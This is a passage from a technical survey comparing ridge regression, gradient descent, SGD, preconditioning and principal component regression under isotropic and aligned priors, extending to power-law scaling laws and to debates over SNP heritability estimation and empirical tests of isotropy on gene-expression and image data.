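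We can see where the large gap comes from in a fixed design, where the error is measured at the training points and Σ equals Σ̂. Suppose there are 10,000 samples and 10,000 uncorrelated features, one with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.01. The signal and the noise each have variance 1. The table gives the excess risk at the best penalty or stopping time for two ways of distributing the signal.

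| Method | All signal in the strong feature | Isotropic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting zero | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0166 | 0.498 |
| Gradient flow | 0.0020 | 0.498 |

In the first column, ridge regression needs a small penalty to fit the strong feature but a large one to suppress noise from the 9,999 others. The best compromise, λ = 0.1, loses 9% of the strong weight and keeps 9% of the noise in each weak direction. By t = 4, gradient flow has learned 98% of the strong weight and fit only 4% of the noise in each weak direction.

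The relative gap widens with n. With n samples, n features and a variance of 1/√n for the weak features, the best ridge risk is about 2/√n, while the risk of gradient flow is of order (ln n)²/n. At a million samples, the risk is 0.0019 for ridge and 0.000043 for gradient flow. In the table's second column, ridge regression wins by too little to show.

Under an isotropic prior, the risk ratio of tuned gradient flow to tuned ridge regression lies between 1 and 1.21. Stark and Steinberger show that the ratio exceeds 1 except in special cases, and write that early stopping can't be statistically efficient. Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, so they treat the two methods as equivalent under this prior. The subtitle of their paper says that implicit regularization dominates explicit regularization, but the large differences they find require an anisotropic prior, which Stark and Steinberger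 exclude, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Neither paper settles how gradient descent compares with ridge regression when the penalty can be negative, though Wu and colleagues conjecture that descent remains competitive if it can take larger steps.

### One pass over the data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each sample, and here it uses each sample only once. Wu and colleagues prove that neither SGD nor ordinary gradient descent is better on all problems. In their example where SGD wins, one feature with variance n^(−0.9) carries the whole signal, whose variance is 1, and at least n² other features share a total variance of about 1.

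These weak features create an implicit penalty of about 1/n. However long gradient descent runs, it misses a fraction of roughly 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the strong weight, because the weak features fit part of the responses. Its excess risk is therefore at least of order n^(−0.2), even without noise. In SGD, fitting one sample with the weak features has almost no effect on the prediction for the next, so the strong weight can keep growing. The excess risk of SGD is at most of order (log n)/n.

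This advantage appears only at very large sample sizes. With a million samples and the step sizes in the theorem, SGD would still miss roughly three quarters of the signal variance, compared with about 4% for gradient descent. If the eigenvalues of Σ decay fast and without large gaps, and the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD.

### Preconditioned descent

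A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient at every step, usually to speed up training. If p exceeds n, P also determines which interpolator gradient descent converges to, and choosing P is equivalent to choosing the penalty weighting W = P⁻¹ discussed earlier.

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which preconditions by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In linear regression the Fisher matrix is Σ, up to a constant, so natural gradient descent corresponds to W = Σ and finds the interpolator whose predictions have the smallest mean square.

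The matrix has to be the population covariance. With the sample covariance instead, every update stays in the span of the training samples, so descent converges to the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator, although by a different path.

The weighting W = Σ minimises the variance, as noted earlier, at σ²/(γ − 1). Which method has the smaller bias depends on the prior. In the two-block model with feature variances 4 and 1 and γ = 2, let w again be the share of the expected squared length of β in the strong features. The excess risks are

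ordinary descent: r² + 1.25σ²

natural gradient: (0.5 + 1.5w)r² + σ²

so natural gradient descent wins if

w < 1/3 + σ²/(6r²).

Under an isotropic prior, w is 1/2, and natural gradient descent wins only if r² is less than σ². If all the signal is in the weak features, natural gradient descent wins at every noise level. If all the signal is in the strong features, ordinary gradient descent wins when r² exceeds σ²/4.

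Amari and colleagues also study priors with covariance Σ_β ∝ Σᵃ. They prove that without noise, the better training method changes at some a between −1 and 0. In the two-block model, it changes at a = −1/2, where w is 1/3. Ordinary descent can therefore win even when the true weights are somewhat larger on the weak features.

A preconditioner between those of ordinary and natural gradient descent can beat both. With an isotropic prior and r² = σ² = 1 in the two-block model, ordinary and natural gradient descent both have an excess risk of 2.25, while P = Σ^(−1/2) has 2.12. Amari and colleagues note that some adaptive optimisers use a similar square-root scaling. All three solutions fit the noisy data exactly, and tuned ridge regression does better on the same problem, with an excess risk of 1.54.

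Omitted independent features, which act as extra noise, also favour natural gradient descent. Early stopping can instead favour ordinary gradient descent by reducing its variance. Without noise, stopping each method at its best time does not change which one wins, either for an isotropic prior or for Σ_β ∝ Σ⁻¹.

Amari and colleagues tested whether these patterns carry over to neural networks by training small two-layer networks to imitate a "teacher" network on image data. They used up to 100,000 unlabelled images to estimate the Fisher matrix. As they added label noise, error rose faster under ordinary gradient descent than under natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also gained the advantage when they built the teacher by changing mainly the parameters that least affected the student's output. They call the analogy with misaligned linear weights "rather superficial" because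 network training is not a convex problem. With few unlabelled images, natural gradient descent gave results similar to those of ordinary gradient descent, as the linear theory predicts.

### Principal component regression

Principal component regression (PCR) fits least squares using only the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance. It keeps each direction completely or drops it, so g is either 1 or 0. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether dropping the low-variance directions is safe, which is a disagreement about the prior. Mosteller and Tukey defended dropping them, arguing that "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean", while Hotelling and later Jolliffe objected that low-variance components can matter for the response.

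Under an isotropic prior, PCR minimizes the averaged risk by keeping exactly the directions with s > λ*. These are the directions of which tuned ridge regression keeps more than half (g* > 1/2). *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) derives this threshold from an exact formula for the limiting risk for any Σ.

At the threshold, PCR does worse than tuned ridge regression because it must either keep or drop each direction entirely. Its averaged risk under an isotropic prior is at most twice that of tuned ridge regression, because (s + λ*)/s is at most 2 in the directions it keeps and (s + λ*)/λ* is at most 2 in those it drops. In the running example with γ = 2, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the best PCR keeps about 86% of the nonzero components and has an excess risk of 2.85, compared with 2.56 for ridge regression. The ratio is close to two in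 the fixed design with one strong feature, where the best PCR has an excess risk of 0.99 under the isotropic prior, compared with 0.498 for ridge regression.

If all the signal in that design is in the strong feature, PCR with one component has an excess risk of 0.0001, which is 20 times lower than gradient flow's and 166 times lower than ridge regression's. So PCR wins when the signal lies in a few high-variance directions and the other directions contain only noise.

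Dhillon and coworkers proved in 2013 that, in a fixed design, PCR has at most four times the risk of ridge regression for every β. The bound holds when PCR drops the directions with s below λ. In those directions ridge regression shrinks each coefficient by at least half, and in the others it keeps at least half of the noise. Risk is squared error, so ridge regression has at least a quarter of PCR's risk in every direction.

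With random features and p comparable to n, PCR is also hampered by the difference between the sample eigenvectors and those of Σ. Wu and Xu avoided this by using the eigenvectors of Σ itself, an idealised method that Green and Romanov call "oracle PCR". Suppose one direction has variance τ and carries all the signal, every other direction has variance 1, and γ = 2. If τ is below 1 + √2 (about 2.41), the leading sample eigenvector is asymptotically perpendicular to the true one. Even at τ = 5, it captures only 58% of the squared length of β. Green and Romanov find that the best number of components in such models can be a handful, a fixed fraction or all of them, depending on τ, γ and the noise, even though the signal lies entirely in a few leading eigenvectors of Σ.

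## Power-law spectra and learning rates

The comparisons so far mostly concern the size of the excess risk at fixed p/n. In many data sets, though, the eigenvalues of Σ fall roughly as a power law, with no clear cutoff. Theorists then treat the number of features as infinite and study how fast the excess risk falls as n grows.

In this section, the i-th eigenvalue of Σ is i^(−a) with a > 1, and βᵢ is the component of the true weights along the i-th eigenvector. The condition a > 1 keeps the total feature variance finite; for a = 2, the total is about 1.64.

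### An isotropic prior with infinitely many features

The prior covariance (r²/p)I has no useful limit as p grows. With r² fixed, the variance of each weight and the average signal variance (r²/p) tr(Σ) both shrink to zero. For infinitely many features, an isotropic prior gives every βᵢ the same variance, here 1. The average signal variance E[βᵀΣβ] is then the sum of i^(−a), which is finite, but E‖β‖² is infinite. If the weights are Gaussian, ‖β‖ is also infinite with probability 1.

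The ratio r²/σ² therefore loses its meaning, but the best ridge penalty λ* is still σ²/n divided by the variance of a single weight. That variance is 1 here, so λ* = σ²/n.

Much of the theory of kernel methods does not cover these weights, because their length is infinite. A kernel method fits least squares in a feature space, often infinite-dimensional, using only the inner products k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. The functions xᵀβ with finite ‖β‖ form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and kernel theory usually assumes that the true function lies in this space. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, xᵀβ is a Gaussian process with covariance k. Karvonen and H. (2026), in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, recall the classical result that such a process lies in its own RKHS with probability zero if that space is infinite-dimensional.

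*Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) explains why with a trace calculation. Let K be the m × m matrix of kernel values at m points. Among functions that match a random draw at those points, the smallest squared RKHS norm averages tr(KK⁻¹) = m, which grows without limit as one adds points.

A larger space can contain the draws. Driscoll proved in 1973 that a Gaussian process lies in a given RKHS with probability either zero or one, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) states the condition that determines which. With power-law eigenvalues, we can check this condition by replacing ‖β‖² with the weaker norm that sums i^(−as)βᵢ². The average of this norm is the sum of i^(−as), which is finite exactly when s > 1/a. For a = 2, the draws lie in every such space with s > 1/2 and in none with s ≤ 1/2.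 *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel* (2024) concludes that the process's own RKHS (s = 0) contains the paths "in basically no situation of interest".

Learning is still possible when β has infinite length. A ridge estimate is a combination of n training samples, so its length is finite and its distance from β is infinite for every n. But the excess risk weights the error in direction i by i^(−a), so it can fall to zero.

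### One pass over sketched data

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, use this prior to study a puzzle about large neural networks. The test error of language models closely follows a neural scaling law,

error = constant + c₁/M^(a₁) + c₂/n^(a₂),

where M is the number of parameters (not the matrix M of earlier sections) and n is the amount of data. Standard statistical theory also has a variance term that grows with M. The fitted formula has none.

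In their model, the learner receives only M random linear combinations of the features, called a sketch. It trains M weights from zero by one-pass SGD on n samples. The step size starts at η and halves at regular intervals, about log n times. The features are Gaussian and the noise variance is 1. The abstract mentions a Gaussian prior, but the theorem assumes only E[ββᵀ] = I, as one would expect for an estimator linear in the responses.

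For a small constant η, and for nearly every sketch when M is large, the average excess risk is of order

M^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a),

ignoring logarithms of n. In simulations with a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for M and 0.34 for n, compared with predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. With a = 2 they were 1.07 and 0.49, compared with 1 and 0.5.

Both exponents follow from counting directions. A model with M weights can represent roughly the M leading directions. The signal variance in the remaining directions is the sum of i^(−a) over i > M, which is about M^(−(a−1))/(a − 1).

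For the data exponent, consider how much SGD learns in n steps. The fraction of βᵢ still missing at the end is roughly exp(−ηn·i^(−a)), so SGD learns the directions whose variance is well above 1/(ηn) and hardly touches those well below it. The number of directions learned is therefore about

k = (ηn)^(1/a),

and the signal variance left over is of order k^(−(a−1)), or n^(−(a−1)/a) for constant η. With a = 2 and a million samples, SGD learns on the order of 1,000 directions and misses a signal variance of about 0.001. Four times as much data doubles the number of directions and halves the error.

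Noise adds about σ²/n to the variance for each direction learned, as it does for each parameter in ordinary least squares. The variance is therefore of order min(M, k)/n. This resolves the puzzle, because a larger model learns no more directions once M exceeds k, and its variance stops growing.

Lin and colleagues describe the variance as being of strictly smaller order than the other terms. Their formulas support this only when M is well below k. Once M exceeds k, the variance is of order η times the bias, so for constant η both fall at the same rate. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the sum of the bias and variance still has the stated order.

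Ayme and Loureiro's bounds on the best linear rule, described earlier, show that no method has a faster rate under an isotropic Gaussian prior with Gaussian noise. For a = 2, σ² = 1, Gaussian features and large n, these bounds imply that the lowest achievable average risk is between 1.57/√n and 3.83/√n. With a large enough sketch, a single pass of SGD matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

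The theorem also implies a way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size M and sample size n. One pass takes about Mn operations, and the two error terms balance when n is proportional to M^a. For a = 2, doubling the model size therefore requires four times as much data.

Learning is far slower if the sum of the eigenvalues barely converges. When the i-th eigenvalue falls as 1/(i log²i), the data term is of order 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of samples.

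### Signals that decay at other rates

A source condition lets the signal decay at its own rate. The version that Lin and colleagues use keeps the components βᵢ uncorrelated and sets the signal variance in direction i to

i^(−a) E[βᵢ²] = i^(−b), with b > 1.

The prior variance of βᵢ is then i^(a−b), so the prior is isotropic if b = a. If b > a, the true weights shrink along the weaker feature directions and are therefore aligned with the stronger ones, while if b < a, they grow along the weaker directions.

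Suppose a method learns the first k directions and ignores the rest. It misses a signal variance of order k^(−(b−1)) and picks up noise of order k/n. The two are equal at k = n^(1/b), where the excess risk is of order

n^(−(b−1)/b).

The rate does not depend on the exponent a, because in the coordinates that make the prior isotropic, the feature variances are i^(−b), and the best linear rule depends only on these variances. Ayme and Loureiro's bounds confirm this rate for generalised ridge regression with Gaussian features and every b > 1. The table gives three cases with a = 2.

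| b | Prior variance of βᵢ | Directions learned | Excess risk | Extra data for a tenfold lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | √i | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 2 (isotropic) | 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 3 | 1/i | n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |

The exponent a still determines whether a standard method can reach these rates. One pass of SGD learns about (ηn)^(1/a) directions, and η can't exceed a constant without making the iteration unstable. If b > a, a constant step size learns more than the n^(1/b) directions worth learning, and a smaller one, η = n^(a/b−1), reduces the number to n^(1/b). If b < a, a single pass is too short. SGD learns only n^(1/a) directions, and its risk is of order n^(−(b−1)/a). With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the risk falls as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/3), and a tenfold lower risk takes 10,000 times as much data. Under the isotropic prior, b = a,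 and one pass at a constant step size is just enough.

When b > a, the variance can become visible again. For example, with a = 2, b = 2.5, n = 1,000,000 samples and a constant step size, the excess risk is about M^(−1.5) + M/n for M up to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. It is lowest near M = 300, at about 0.0005, and roughly twice that at M = 1,000. Increasing M beyond about 300 therefore raises the risk unless one also lowers the step size. The explanation of the missing variance term holds only if b ≤ a or the step size is carefully tuned.

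The SGD theorem holds for 1 < b < a + 1, which excludes the last row of the table. At b = a + 1 and beyond, the upper and lower bounds of Lin and colleagues no longer match. This boundary has another meaning: E‖β‖² is the sum of i^(a−b), which is finite only if b > a + 1. The theorem therefore covers priors whose draws have infinite expected length, while classical kernel theory mostly covers truths of finite length. (In that theory, as Wu and colleagues note, gradient descent attains the optimal rate under every source condition.)

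Kernel papers often write the source condition with a parameter r, requiring Σ^(1/2−r)β to have finite length. At r = 1/2, this means that β itself has finite length. Ayme and Loureiro translate the condition into a prior with covariance proportional to Σ^(2r−1), which is isotropic at r = 1/2. The condition and the prior are compatible when there are finitely many features. With infinitely many, a draw from the isotropic prior meets the original condition only for r < (a − 1)/(2a), which is 1/4 when a = 2. Treating such a draw as if it met the condition at r = 1/2 would give a learning exponent of a/(a + 1). For a = 2, that is 2/3, while the correct exponent is 1/2.

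### Using the data more than once

If one pass is too short, an obvious remedy is to make several. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, prove that this works when b < a. As long as the total number of steps L is at most about n^(a/b), the excess risk is of order

M^(−(b−1)) + L^(−(b−1)/a).

This is the error of one pass over L fresh samples, so up to that point repeated data are as good as new data, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. At L = n^(a/b), the second term reaches the optimal n^(−(b−1)/b). With a = 2 and b = 1.5, this takes about n^(1/3) passes, which is 10 for a thousand samples and 100 for a million. In simulations with these exponents, 10,000 features and M = 1,000, the fitted slopes were close to the predicted 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many passes.

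Under an isotropic prior, a equals b and the useful number of passes is n⁰ = 1, so repeating data cannot improve the learning rate. Assuming isotropy therefore leads to the wrong conclusion when the weights grow along the weaker directions. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) extends the one-pass and multi-pass results to batch sizes that change during training under the same two power laws.

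### Solvable models of neural scaling laws

Two years before the one-pass theorem, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, had found a different data exponent with an isotropic prior. Their inputs also have power-law variances, and the learner also sees M random combinations of them. The target's weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Maloney and colleagues want the target to depend on every input direction, so that the problem keeps getting harder as the number of directions grows. The learner fits ridge regression exactly, with the best penalty, and the responses contain no noise. The error is then approximately proportional to

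(1/M + 1/n)^(a−1).

When the amount of data limits the error, the error falls as n^(−(a−1)), compared with n^(−(a−1)/a) for one-pass SGD. For a = 2, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 10 instead of about 3. An exact fit to n noiseless samples can recover about n directions, but with noise only n^(1/a) of them are worth learning. Removing the noise alone would not improve the rate of one-pass SGD, because its bias also falls as n^(−(a−1)/a).

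In the noiseless model, n should grow in proportion to M, while the one-pass theorem implies that n should grow like M^a. The power laws of Maloney and colleagues hold only while M and n are both well below the number of input directions.

Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solves the same model for every ridge penalty, whereas the original solution covered only the limit of no penalty. Without label noise, swapping M and n leaves the error unchanged. The simple formula is accurate for a = 2 and whenever one of M and n is much larger than the other. At M = n, Zhang's result is 9% above the formula for a = 1.5 and 28% below it for a = 3. The best penalty is positive even though the responses are noiseless, because signal that the M features cannot represent acts as noise.

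Published fits to language models don't clearly favour either exponent. Lin and colleagues quote a fit by Hoffmann and coworkers, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. They also quote a later revision by Besiroglu and coworkers, with 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Given these parameter exponents and an isotropic prior, the one-pass theorem predicts data exponents of 0.25 for the first fit and 0.26 for the second, while the noiseless model predicts 0.34 and 0.35. The first fit is closer to the one-pass theorem and the second to the noiseless model. Both models are linear and use squared error, unlike language models, so even a close match would be weak evidence.

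More recent models often drop isotropy. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, keeps the random-feature framework but gives the target's coefficients a power-law decay, then compares optimisers by treating each as a preconditioner. Power-law scaling can also arise from data with no explicit power-law structure. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and coworkers in which it appeared for random walks on graphs.

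### From inputs to features

All these linear results assume a power law in the features. A kernel or a neural network computes its features from the inputs, so a power law in the inputs may not carry over to the features. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) shows that, for Gaussian inputs with a > 1 and kernels that are a fixed power of the inner product, the kernel's eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the input spectrum, up to logarithms.

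In the quadratic case, the product of inputs i and j has a variance of about (ij)^(−a). The number of pairs with ij below some limit L is about L log L, which exceeds L only by a logarithmic factor, so the sorted variances follow almost the original power law. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves a similar result for random projections followed by a polynomial activation, again with a logarithmic correction, which depends on the polynomial's degree.

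If the input variances fall more slowly, with an exponent α between 0 and 1, their sum diverges as the input dimension d grows, and the problem stays high-dimensional. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) find that power-law inputs can still reduce the amount of data needed. Kernel ridge regression needs about dᵐ samples to learn the degree-m part of a target when inputs are isotropic, but only about d^(m(1−α)) when the target is sufficiently aligned with the high-variance power-law inputs. For a quadratic target with d = 10,000 and α = 0.5, this reduces the number of samples from about 100 million to about 10,000.

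For α above 1, the classical rates return only if the target decays fast enough. Rizzi and colleagues find that when the decay rate is below a threshold, an unpenalised fit learns each degree abruptly instead of gradually. The linear model with d features has a similar threshold at b = 1. When b < 1, most of the signal variance lies in the weakest directions, and the error hardly falls until the method has learned a number of directions comparable to d. Rizzi and colleagues also find that, without a penalty, the variance settles at a constant as the number of samples grows, so the excess risk does not fall to zero when the responses are noisy.

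## Whether real coefficients are isotropic

An isotropic prior implies that the average squared weight is the same at every level of feature variance. Geneticists have argued about a version of this assumption for more than a decade, because their estimates of how much of a trait is inherited depend on it. Gene expression and image data offer further evidence, some of it clearly against isotropy.

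### The heritability of height

The human genome has millions of sites, called SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), where some people have a different DNA letter from others. A person's genotype at a SNP is the number of copies (zero, one or two) they carry of the less common letter. In 2009, the SNPs that geneticists had linked to height explained about 5% of its variance, while studies of relatives attributed about 80% to genes.

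*Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height* (Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, 2010) looked for the missing heritability by fitting all the SNPs at once. The study had 3,925 unrelated people and 294,831 SNPs, so γ was about 75. It standardised the SNPs to unit variance and gave each an independent effect with mean zero and the same variance, which is an isotropic prior.

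With so few people, the individual effects are out of reach. But under this prior, the covariance between two people's heights is r²/p times the inner product of their standardised genotypes. One can therefore estimate r² and σ² from how much more alike in height people are when their genotypes are more alike. The SNP heritability is then

h² = r²/(r² + σ²),

the share of the variance in height that the SNPs explain together.

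The original estimate was 45%, with a standard error of 8.3%. Yang and coworkers (2011) got 44.8% in another sample, with a standard error of 2.9%. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports 44.7% in a sample of 14,419 African Americans, but notes that distant relatives hidden in such samples might bias the result. SNPs on a chip track the causal variants imperfectly, and *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* gives a figure of 54% after correcting for this.

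### Standardising is choosing a prior

Because isotropy depends on the units of the features, standardising them is part of choosing the prior. If the less common letter has frequency f, the number of copies has variance 2f(1 − f). If every standardised SNP has the same effect variance, one copy of a rare letter typically has a larger effect than one copy of a common letter. If Yang and colleagues had put the same prior on the raw counts, rare and common letters would have had the same typical effect per copy, and rare SNPs would have contributed much less heritability.

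Geneticists model the expected heritability of a SNP with allele frequency f as proportional to [f(1 − f)]^(1+α). Setting α = −1 gives the standard model, and α = 0 gives an isotropic prior on raw counts. The table compares SNPs with f = 5% and f = 50%.

| α | Relative heritability | Relative variance of the effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 5.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |

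Doug Speed and coworkers, the standard model's main critics, came to recommend the middle value. Natural selection is a reason to expect a negative α, since it tends to keep letters with large harmful effects rare.

### The rival model

Speed's model, LDAK (linkage disequilibrium adjusted kinships), also lets the prior variance depend on the correlation between neighbouring SNPs, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. The expected heritability of SNP j is proportional to

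[fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)]^(1+α) · wⱼ · qⱼ,

where qⱼ measures how reliably the genotype is known and wⱼ is a weight that is smaller for SNPs with many correlated neighbours. Speed and Cai, in *Reevaluation of SNP heritability in complex human traits*, give the simplest case. Under LDAK, two perfectly correlated SNPs together contribute half as much heritability as two uncorrelated ones. Under the standard model, the two pairs contribute the same amount.

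The correlated pair has one eigenvector with feature variance 2 and another with variance 0, while an uncorrelated SNP has variance 1. If the weight of an uncorrelated SNP has prior variance 1, LDAK assigns a prior variance of 1/2 to the weight along the eigenvector with feature variance 2. The true weights are then smaller where the features vary more, which is the opposite of the alignment considered in earlier sections.

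The earlier example of Stark and Steinberger's estimates, where half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.8 and half are 0.2, shows how much this can matter. If the true heritability is 50%, their estimates of r² and σ² put it at 55% when all the signal is in the high-variance half and at 6% when it is all in the low-variance half.

Simulations in *Quantifying Missing Heritability at Known GWAS Loci* show a similar asymmetry. The simulated diseases had 10,000 causal variants on real genotypes, with an increasing share drawn from low-frequency SNPs, which tend to be less correlated with their neighbours. Depending on that share, the default heritability estimate was slightly too high or far too low.

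### How far the estimates moved

For height, switching to LDAK made little difference to the estimate. *Heritability Estimation Approaches Utilizing Genome‐Wide Data*, a review, attributes this to underestimates in weakly correlated regions of the genome cancelling overestimates in strongly correlated ones. For hypertension and type 1 diabetes, LDAK raised the estimates by about a quarter. In seminar slides, Speed (2015) remarked that whether SNPs explain 50% or 60% of heritability is "not a big deal". The gap was larger in 2017, when Speed and Cai's estimates across 19 traits averaged 43% above those from GCTA, the software that implements Yang and colleagues' model.

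The standard model's developers addressed this with GCTA-LDMS, which sorts SNPs into groups by frequency and local correlation and estimates a separate variance for each group. The coefficients then need to be isotropic only within each group. Speed and Cai's heritability estimates were still 25% higher than those from GCTA-LDMS.

A later comparison suggests that both single-formula models can overestimate heritability. *Efficient variance components analysis across millions of genomes* introduces a fast grouped method and applies it to 291,273 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, with SNPs divided into eight groups. Across 18 traits, SumHer, a version of LDAK that needs only published association statistics, gave estimates averaging 25% higher than the grouped method's. LD score regression (LDSC), which also uses published statistics but assigns every SNP the same expected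 heritability, gave estimates 67% higher. The grouped method can also be wrong, but it requires weaker assumptions about how variance depends on frequency and correlation.

In 2020, Speed, Holmes and Balding compared heritability models on 31 genome-wide studies. They found that a model from the developers of LDSC, which lets variance depend on dozens of properties of each SNP, was more realistic than LDAK, and that adding features of LDAK improved it. By then neither side defended equal variances for all SNPs as the best description of the genome.

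The simpler models are still used, though, and the choice of model can change the main heritability estimate. *Alzheimer disease is (sometimes) highly heritable*, a systematic review from 2025, reports that estimates from one large data set rose from 7% with LDSC to 21% with LDAK. In the UK Biobank comparison, LDSC gave the higher estimates, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. Some researchers now report results from several models. *Genetic influences on circulating retinol and its relationship to human health*, for example, gives results for LDSC and two forms of LDAK.

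### High heritability without accurate prediction

*Phenome-wide heritability analysis of the UK Biobank* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes heritability as an upper bound on how useful genetic prediction can be. A prediction method can fall far short of this bound because it has to estimate the true weights, while heritability is defined by the true weights themselves. Dobriban and Wager's limiting risk depends on γ and the spectrum of Σ as well as on the signal strength.

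As van de Wiel (2019) notes, the variances that determine heritability also determine the ridge penalty. For standardised features, the best penalty under an isotropic prior is

λ* = γ(1 − h²)/h²,

or about 92 for the 2010 height data. If all 294,831 SNPs were uncorrelated, the isotropic risk formula implies that ridge regression with this penalty would explain only 0.27% of the variance in height, even though the SNPs explain 45%. Predicting half of the heritable part would take about 508,000 people. Real SNPs are correlated, which leaves fewer directions to learn and makes the task easier, but 3,925 people are still far too few.

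With enough data, prediction approaches the bound. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* uses data from 5.4 million people and identifies 12,111 SNPs that explain 40% of the variance in height in new samples of European ancestry. A predictor that uses about a million SNPs explains 45%. Since out-of-sample accuracy doesn't depend on a prior, this strongly supports the heritability that Yang and colleagues estimated from 3,925 people.

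The 12,111 SNPs associated with height account for nearly all of its heritability due to common SNPs, and they lie in segments that cover only about 21% of the genome. The effects are therefore spread less evenly than the isotropic Gaussian prior assumes, although they are far too numerous to call sparse in the usual sense. Averaging over that prior evidently still gave an estimate close to the correct total heritability due to common SNPs for height.

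In people of other ancestries, the same 12,111 SNPs explain only about 10–20% of the variance. The effect sizes are similar across ancestries, so the difference probably arises because allele frequencies and the correlations between SNPs differ. In regression terms, the test data have a different Σ from the training data.

### Rats and handwritten digits

The direct evidence against isotropy comes from much smaller samples. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) began with data from 64 rats, using the expression levels of 3,116 genes in the liver to predict ten clinical chemistry measurements. They standardised all the variables and chose the ridge penalty for each response by tenfold cross-validation.

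With 50 randomly chosen genes, Kobak and colleagues found a clear best penalty above zero, and much smaller penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten responses. For four others the best penalty was larger, but penalties near zero gave almost as low an error. They report the same effect in several other genomic data sets.

An isotropic prior could explain this only if the measurements contained almost no noise. With standardised features, the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ average about p/n = γ, and λ* = γσ²/r², so if signal and noise had equal variance, the best penalty would be about as large as a typical nonzero eigenvalue. A best penalty near zero requires σ² to be tiny compared with r², which is hard to believe for blood chemistry. However, cross-validation curves from 64 rats are noisy, and the ten responses come from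 the same animals, so they are not independent confirmations.

Kobak and colleagues tried negative penalties on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but not on the rat data. They turned each image into 2,000 random nonlinear features, trained on 64 images at a time, and predicted the digit's value from 0 to 9. The best penalty was about −80 in their units, or −1.25 in the notation used here. That figure comes from the 80 of 100 training sets whose smallest squared singular value exceeded 100. They had to leave out the others because the error diverges when a negative penalty cancels an eigenvalue. Across all 100 sets, the error still fell until the penalty reached about −35, or −0.55.

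Low noise can't explain a negative optimal penalty, because the optimal penalty under an isotropic prior is never below zero. Kobak and colleagues attribute it to alignment, which makes the implicit penalty from low-variance directions too strong, and Wu and Xu's theory later supported this explanation. Kobak and colleagues also cite the success of principal component regression on many data sets of this shape as evidence of alignment.

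Kobak and colleagues simulate the effect with features that are all slightly positively correlated with each other and true weights that are all equal, so β points exactly along the leading eigenvector. With 64 samples, 1,000 features and a signal variance ten times that of the noise, the best penalty was −2.3 in this report's notation. Under an isotropic prior with the same signal variance, it would be +1.7. At this sample size, the optimum became negative only above about 600 features. The researchers concede that real data never have such perfect alignment.

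### Targets in image kernels

In kernel regression, the features are the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, measure how the target function divides among them with a curve C(k), the share of the target's variance in the k leading eigenfunctions. Under an isotropic prior, the expected signal variance in each direction is proportional to its eigenvalue, so C(k) should roughly follow those k directions' share of the total feature variance.

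This implies that two tasks with the same eigenvalues should have similar curves, but Canatar and colleagues found pairs of tasks with similar eigenvalues and different curves. They first used the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of an infinitely wide neural network, in this case with two layers. The eigenvalues for telling zeros from ones in MNIST were very similar to those for telling eights from nines, but C(k) rose faster for zeros and ones, and the error fell faster too. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were also similar, but the curves for the targets were very different.

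At least one task in each pair must therefore depart from the isotropic average. This is weaker evidence against isotropy than it seems, because a few leading eigenfunctions can hold much of the variance, in which case single draws from an isotropic prior also vary a lot. Still, an easy task and a hard one can have the same spectrum, so an average over an isotropic prior is a poor guide to either.

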